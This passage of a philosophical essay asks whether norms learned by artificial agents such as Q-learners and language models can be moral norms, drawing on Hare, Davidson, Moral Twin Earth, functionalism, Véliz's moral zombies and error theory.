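Failing a test is not conclusive either, because people also help less when they must give up more to do it, and some behave worse when nobody is looking. For this reason, Mao and colleagues wanted a test that people could also take. If volunteers who plainly care about hunger share less in private, then sharing less in private does not show that an agent lacks a moral norm.

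We can apply all five tests to the scolding as well as to the sharing, and this may be the more important use, because reactions keep a norm in place. Suppose one agent throws berries away until all the piles are equal, while another takes an extra berry to a sick neighbour and leaves the piles unequal. If the group scolds the second agent and ignores the first, it is enforcing equal piles, whatever its members say about hunger.

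## If a system's norms work like moral norms, are they moral norms?

If a norm among programs passed all five tests for telling a moral norm from a proxy, some philosophers would call it a moral norm. Others would say that programs can at best have something that resembles one. Translation is a useful place to start, because people face a similar problem when they have to decide whether an unfamiliar society's word means "good" or "wrong".

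### Hare's missionary

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book. The book gives the islanders' word for "good", which happens to be "good" too. The missionary applies it to meek and gentle people, while the islanders apply it to people who are bold and collect more scalps than average. The islanders find the missionary's choices surprising, but they understand that the missionary is commending people.

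Hare used such cases against the idea that "good" stands for some describable quality. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (Merli, 2020) explains that the argument assumes people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing. If "good" meant "gentle" to the missionary and "rich in scalps" to the islanders, both could be right about the same warrior, and they would not disagree. But they plainly do disagree about him. Hare concluded that both sides use "good" to endorse something, and that this is the word's primary meaning.

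Hare held that a person's moral principles are the universal principles the person acts on. If he is right, a group of programs could have a word for "wrong" even if they condemned nothing that we condemn. But endorsement and condemnation are not enough to make a principle moral. *Is Moral a Dirty Word* recounts Philippa Foot's reply that never treading on the lines between paving stones would not be a moral principle, even if somebody always kept to it and expected others to do the same. Foot thought a moral principle had to be serious and to concern human good and harm. On this view, there is a limit to how strange a group's standards can be before it is a mistake to translate its words as "good" and "wrong".

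### The principle of charity

Donald Davidson considered how someone could translate a language without a grammar book. Suppose an islander says "blick" whenever it rains. The islander may mean that it is raining and be right, or may mean that the sun is shining and be wrong every time. What people say depends on both what they mean and what they believe, and the interpreter knows neither. Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, the interpreter should assume that speakers are mostly consistent and, in the interpreter's own judgement, mostly right. This gives the interpreter a rough idea of what the speakers believe, which can be used to work out what they mean.

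Davidson thought this assumption was necessary because, without it, any translation would fit any evidence, as long as the interpreter attributed enough mistakes to the speakers. He still allowed for some disagreement, because some mistakes are easy to understand. For example, someone who says "blick" under a lawn sprinkler has probably mistaken the water for rain.

Davidson later extended the principle of charity to values, where it seems to conflict with Hare's story. If the islanders commended only things that seemed pointless to us, we would have less reason to think they were commending at all. Hare's islanders are easier to understand than they first appear because, like most people at home, they admire courage. Programs might share much less with us, so a charitable interpreter would have less evidence for interpreting them.

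### Moral Twin Earth

A modern argument builds on Hare's to challenge *moral naturalism*, the view that there are moral facts and that they are natural facts, which people can study empirically. It borrows from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. If a visitor from Earth says "water is H₂O" and a local says "water is not H₂O", they aren't disagreeing, because each uses "water" to refer to the liquid that people on their own planet have been dealing with all along.

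Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons asked what would happen if moral words worked in the same way. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives a short version of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. A naturalist has to explain how moral words come to refer to natural properties. One proposal is that "right" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's praise and blame. If people on Earth end up praising acts because they maximise happiness, "right" refers to maximising happiness.
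2. On Moral Twin Earth, people use the word "right" just as we do to guide their conduct and to praise and blame one another. But a different property regulates their use of it, such as respect for certain duties.
3. According to the proposal, the two words refer to different properties.
4. Suppose someone from Earth says it is right to break a promise to make more people happy, and someone from Moral Twin Earth says it is not. Both could be speaking the truth, and they would not be disagreeing, any more than the two speakers were about water.
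5. But these two people do seem to disagree. The proposal must therefore be wrong about moral words.

Merli, one of several critics of the argument, says that the story leaves out too much. People on Earth already hold very different moral views, and a naturalist has to explain how they can all mean the same thing by "right". One explanation is that the word refers to whatever people would settle on after long and careful reflection. People on the two planets would then use the word differently only if that reflection led them to different conclusions, and the story gives no reason why it would. If it did, our own better-informed successors would have considered the other planet's theory and rejected it. Merli thinks these successors would deny that people on the two planets meant the same thing by "right", and that we should trust their judgement over our first impression. This reply is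 weaker if the two final theories are very similar. Merli finds it implausible that two such similar theories could both be stable, but defers the argument.

Others deny that people must mean the same thing in order to disagree. Two people who know all the facts about chess can still argue about whether it is a sport, because they want to use the word differently. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell suggested in 2013 that the dispute with Moral Twin Earth is of this kind. Merli's version separates the question of what is morally right from that of what to do. People on the two planets could give different but correct answers to the first and still disagree about the second. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes a similar point. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth could know everything about what is right in our sense and in theirs, and still have to decide which to act on.

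The fifth step is also disputed. In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, Dowell (2014) asks what should count as evidence about the meaning of moral words, since knowing how to use our own word doesn't obviously qualify us to judge what a word means in a language that nobody speaks. Jorn Sonderholm similarly argued that our intuitions about the case are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended those intuitions in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Dowell's objection would carry less weight if the other speakers were programs we could question.

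### Does "zed" mean "wrong"?

Imagine a population of programs that trade berries on credit. Each keeps notes of what it owes, and the others can read them. When a program deletes old notes, the others send the signal "zed" and refuse to trade with it for a day. People often throw away old notes, so this reaction looks strange to us.

A charitable observer looks for a translation that makes the programs mostly right. Suppose the programs signalled "zed" at 100 deletions, of which 60 hid an unpaid debt and 40 hid nothing. They were right 60 times if "zed" means "cheating", and every time if it means "deleting notes". "Cheating" could still be the right translation, because the programs may be unable to see what a deleted note contained. The 40 mistakes would then be understandable, like suspecting an innocent person who runs out of a shop. The observer could test this by giving the programs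 backup copies of the notes. If they stopped signalling at harmless deletions, "cheating" would be the better translation.

The observer could also check whether the signal depends on punishment or on the group's own rules:

| Possible meaning | A deletion that will go unpunished | A deletion that is known to hide no debt | A deletion that hides a debt, in a group with no rule against it |
|---|---|---|---|
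| "Will be punished" | Not zed | Zed only if others still punish it | Not zed |
| "Against our rules" | Zed | Zed | Not zed |
| "Cheating" | Zed | Not zed | Zed |

Even in the last case, "zed" might mean one kind of wrong, as "theft" does, and not wrongness in general. To mean "wrong", it would have to apply to other acts, such as lying about a harvest. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) describes a related requirement for having any concept at all. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A program that could only ever send "zed" in response to a deletion would not meet this requirement.

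Hare would accept "zed" as a word for "wrong" if the programs used it to condemn. The causal proposal instead requires that the same property regulate both words. Deleting notes is not what regulates our use of "wrong", but a more general property could regulate both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* describes David Copp's view that to be good is to be conducive to social cooperation. If to be wrong is, correspondingly, to undermine cooperation, deleting notes could be wrong among these programs and innocent among people, and "zed" and "wrong" could still refer to the same thing.

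Freiman's *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* defends an Aristotelian naturalism on which moral goodness is relative to the human kind. This helps with Moral Twin Earth, whose people presumably live human lives, but it makes "zed" harder to translate because programs are not human. Foot's reference to human good and harm raises the same difficulty. But it seems arbitrary to deny that a population has a moral vocabulary because of what its members are made of. If the programs had interests that an unpaid debt could damage, it would be better to drop "human" from Foot's criterion.

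We could reasonably translate the signal as "wrong" or "cheating" if the programs used it to decide what to do, applied it to unpunished acts and withdrew it when they learned that nobody had lost anything. But the programs might still not understand the signal, just as a phrasebook can contain the right word without understanding it.

### Is doing the work of morality enough?

Functionalists about morality think that a norm that does the job of a moral norm is a moral norm. In this respect, they think morality is more like a heart than a rose. An artificial heart that pumps blood does the job of a heart, whereas a silk rose is not a rose, however lifelike it is.

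*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defends "mind-less morality", in which an agent can be moral without free will, mental states or responsibility. Its test is whether the agent reacts to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. The answers depend on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer chooses to consider. A Q-learner seems to change its own rules if we see only its moves, but if we also see its program, we find one fixed procedure for updating a table.

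Morality is then defined by a threshold on what the observer measures. An agent is good if all its actions satisfy the threshold and evil if any action does not. For foraging programs, the threshold might be a limit of two berries taken from a neighbour's pile, so a program that took three even once would be evil.

This approach has the advantage of covering animals and organisations, which can do good and harm even when it is unclear what, if anything, they think. But it doesn't explain what makes a threshold moral. An observer could just as easily limit how many steps an agent takes in a day and call every agent that exceeds the limit evil. The definition seems to need an account of morality before anyone can apply it.

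John Danaher's *ethical behaviourism* is a more cautious view, and it concerns what we owe to robots rather than whether they have norms of their own. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher argues that if a robot consistently behaves like a being to whom we have moral duties, we should accept the same duties towards the robot. His claim is about evidence. He allows that consciousness may be what really matters, but says that we can only detect it through behaviour, in which he includes observable brain activity.

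The same reasoning applies to norms. We infer that our neighbours act from concern for others by watching and listening to them, but we also rely on other things we know about them, so it can be fair to demand more evidence from programs. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020) argues that the theory is strongest when it looks for the best available explanation of behaviour, and that a robot's design then matters too. If engineers trained a program to imitate caring people, imitation is a serious rival explanation for its caring behaviour, whereas we have no comparable reason to suspect most people of imitating.

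The philosopher Julia Haas has a more direct reason to think reward learning and morality are compatible. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, Haas holds that assigning value is fundamental to what minds do, and that they value abstract things like equality and justice as well as food. In *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, Haas proposes to study human moral cognition using the principles of reinforcement learning and use the results to build artificial systems. Its example is an agent in a small grid that learns to trade off money against fair dealing.

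If Haas is right about people, we can't dismiss a program's norms just because it learned them from rewards. But a program can make the same choices as people without having what produces those choices in people. People reject unfair offers partly because they resent them, and a program could learn to reject the same offers without anything like resentment. Opponents of functionalism disagree about whether that difference matters.

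### Reasons that an agent endorses

Kant described a shopkeeper who gives every customer the correct change because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper treats his customers fairly, but Kant denied that his honesty had moral worth. By the same reasoning, a program's sharing seems to lack moral worth if the program shares only because sharing raises its score.

For Kantians, a moral agent governs itself by recognising what morality demands and imposing those demands on its own conduct. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues partly on this basis that algorithms are not moral agents. If a robot offers to carry somebody's heavy groceries, the person's tired arms are not a reason for the robot, because it is only following an instruction. It also can't reflect on its goals and reject them. A killer robot can't become a pacifist, and no chess program switches itself off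 in protest because it considers chess frivolous.

People now argue language models out of their answers every day, sometimes too easily, so Véliz's claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons is dated. The models refuse some tasks on stated moral grounds. A Kantian can reply that training also produced the refusals, so the model has merely received a more elaborate instruction. That reply needs an account of what separates a value from an elaborate instruction, and people's own values must qualify as values under it.

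Requiring endorsement can also be too demanding, since few people have examined their objection to theft and decided to keep it. Semler's more modest requirement is that an agent can notice morally relevant features, treat them as reasons and change its decision when they change. For example, someone dividing money between two people should decide differently on learning that one had stolen from the other. Simple learners that store only estimated rewards can't do this in any general way. A language model may be able to, and experiments can test whether it does.

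### Can an agent value anything without feeling?

Véliz's main argument is that a moral agent must be able to feel. In the philosophy of mind, a *zombie* is an imaginary duplicate of a person that behaves identically but has no experience. A moral zombie would give to charity, apologise and protest against injustice without feeling sympathy or remorse. Véliz holds that "entities that do not feel cannot value", so the zombie's values would be "items on a list", perhaps with numbers to show their importance.

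Suppose someone asks the zombie to stop standing on their foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to that reason, since it has no idea what pain is like. When people consider hurting somebody, they remember being hurt and flinch. Véliz also draws on Hume's point that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act, and quotes David Shoemaker that without feelings "all options are on an equal footing".

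Taken literally, that remark is false of reward learners. An agent that estimates −4 for theft and 0 for honesty ranks honesty above theft, whether or not it feels anything. Véliz needs the stronger claim that ranking options is not the same as caring about them. That is plausible for a table of numbers, but the table lacks any representation of the other agent's loss as well as any feeling, so it isn't obvious that the lack of feeling is why it doesn't care.

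Semler argues that agents can act, have moral concepts, and respond to and understand moral reasons without consciousness. Many desires involve no feeling. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. People can also understand things they have never felt. Someone who has never touched sandpaper can know that it is rough and what it does to wood. Likewise, an agent that had never felt pain could know that those who feel it want it to stop and that causing it counts against an action. To describe what moral understanding involves, Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in your own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. None of these abilities seems to require feeling.

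Véliz grants that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, so she agrees that people can extend their understanding beyond what they have felt. But that person has at least felt other pain, such as a headache. Véliz and Semler disagree over whether an agent that has never felt anything could gain the same understanding. Semler would say that description can supply what experience does not, at least to the degree that moral obligation requires. There is no agreed way to settle this, because a full moral zombie would by definition pass any test.

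Véliz also doubts that rules can capture morality. A program that avoids making people cry will usually avoid hurting them, but it will also refuse to vaccinate children. Programmers can add an exception for vaccination, and later another for the next case. This is a good objection to written rules. Semler replies that the objection is about how engineers build machines, not whether the machines are conscious. A program that has learned from many cases may not be following a list of rules, and a conscious person might follow one rigidly.

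If moral norms require feeling, a population without experiences cannot have them, even if its rules, its reasons and its reactions to every violation are the same as those of a population that does have them. A sentimentalist can accept this odd consequence and say that the first population has an excellent imitation of moral norms, but that is harder to accept when the rules protect people.

### If there are no moral facts

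Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to describe moral facts, and that there are none. J. L. Mackie argued that such facts would be unlike anything else in the universe. In *Troubles on moral twin earth*, Horgan and Timmons (1992) revived part of this argument. Two acts that are alike in every natural respect must be alike morally, and something should explain this connection. They think that we can explain the similar connection between mind and body, but that the explanation does not carry over to morality. In *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth About Morality*, Greene (2002) also rejects moral realism, and argues that ordinary moral talk does so much harm that we should change it.

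If error theorists are right, humans have only the practice of morality, which includes rules, blame, guilt and arguments about who deserves what. We could not then object that programs with the same practice lack the moral facts that would make it genuine, since humans would lack them too. Programs illustrate error theory well, because a researcher can in principle trace every step from random behaviour to a norm of sharing without mentioning a moral fact.

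The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a naturalist reply: moral beliefs may have purely natural causes, but some of those causes could be moral facts. Nicholas Sturgeon argues that we think Hitler was evil because he was evil. His character explains both what he did and why we condemn it. If Copp is right that goodness is what promotes cooperation, then explaining that programs learned to share because it helped them cooperate includes a moral fact, even if the explanation doesn't use the word "good". An error theorist will object that calling cooperation good doesn't make it binding on anyone who would rather cheat.

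Error theory also distinguishes humans from some programs. It says that people make false moral claims, whereas Q-learners that fine one another make no claims. An error theorist might therefore say that simple learners have sanctions without morality, while language models that argue about what is truly wrong have picked up the human practice along with its error.

### Praised into honesty

One objection to the idea that reward-driven agents can have moral norms doesn't depend on any of these positions. Such an agent does everything because of reward. Anyone who does something for a reward isn't doing it for a moral reason. So the agent never acts for a moral reason.

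Saying that an agent follows a norm "because" of reward can mean that past rewards taught it to follow the norm, or that it follows the norm to get a reward now. Suppose a child's parents praise her whenever she owns up to something, and at first she owns up to get the praise. At thirty, she reports a mistake that nobody would have traced to her, because a colleague would otherwise have taken the blame. The praise explains how she became honest, but she is no longer seeking it, and her parents may never hear what she did. If a history of reward ruled out moral motives, hardly anyone would have them.

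Children also learn more than which particular acts earn praise. In Kleiman-Weiner's (2017) account, they are rewarded and punished for their own conduct and see adults make decisions and judgements. From these few, unreliable examples, they form general ideas about how to value other people, which they can apply to new situations. Railton's view of moral learning is similar in this respect.

So the objection fails as a general argument, but this doesn't show that any particular agent has a moral motive. Whether an agent has one depends on what its training produced. A Q-learner chooses actions using its estimate of future reward, so what trained it and what motivates it now are nearly the same. Some other learners adjust their behaviour directly and store no such estimate. A language model receives no more rewards once its training has ended, and what guides it then could be concern for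 people, a habit of pleasing them or something without a simple name.

The comparison with the child has limits too, because she probably started out with some sympathy for others, which a program may lack. Its designers could also have rewarded cruelty and produced an equally consistent agent with the opposite values. To some extent this is true of children, who can grow up among thieves and learn their values. Because training can instil bad values, there is reason to check whether the agent's values are good, but this has less bearing on whether they are moral values, since people raised to despise outsiders also have moral values.

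### Moral, right and praiseworthy

Many disagreements about artificial morality mix up three verdicts. One is that a norm is moral in kind, as opposed to a convention or a strategy. Another is that the norm is right. The third is that those who follow or break it deserve praise or blame. The examples below show how they come apart:

| Norm | Moral in kind? | Right? | Praise or blame for following it? |
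|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers keep to the left | No, it is a convention | It is a perfectly good rule | Hardly any |
| A village shuns a widow for eating fish, because it believes this wrongs her dead husband | Yes, on most accounts | No, in most outsiders' view | Some blame, perhaps less if the villagers had no chance to learn better |
| Four-year-olds condemn hitting | Yes, on most accounts | Yes | A little praise |
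| Q-learners help their majority and exclude a minority | Yes, if solving a problem of cooperation is enough, but no if members must have moral reasons | No, if the minority has interests | None for the programs |

The same ambiguity affects related terms. In *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, Burr and Keeling distinguish three senses of "moral reasoning": the reasoning that the correct moral theory requires, reasoning from an impartial point of view, and any reasoning that uses concepts such as fairness, duty and blame. A program that uses "fairness" to justify a cruel rule reasons morally in the third sense but probably not in the other two. Semler notes that "moral agent" can likewise refer to those who have obligations, those who are answerable to others or those who act competently in moral matters.

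The verdicts are easy to confuse because each seems to support the next. But if a group of programs has moral norms, that does not mean people should respect them, and finding a norm repugnant does not show that it isn't a moral norm.

The hardest question is whether such a system can deserve praise or blame. Floridi and Sanders want to identify moral agents without deciding whether those agents are responsible for anything. Véliz argues that the two questions can't be separated, because being a moral agent means being responsible for one's moral actions. She also warns that if we blame algorithms, the people who designed and deployed them may escape blame. Locking a robot in a cell wouldn't really punish it, since it doesn't value its freedom.

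The warning is a good one, but it concerns the third verdict. It gives us a reason not to blame programs and doesn't settle whether their norms are moral. Norms belong to groups, while blame falls mostly on individuals, and four-year-olds seem to show that a group can have moral norms before its members are fully responsible. Even if a program did deserve some blame, its makers need not deserve any less, just as we can blame a teenager for stealing without excusing the parent who trained them to do it.

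A system's training history may matter more here than it did for motives. We might admire an honest person less if we learned that somebody had implanted their honesty overnight, even if we agreed that they now tell the truth for good reasons. Sanctions differ because they can be worthwhile whether or not they are deserved. Scolding a toddler can be worthwhile because it changes what the toddler does, and the same could be true of sanctioning a program.
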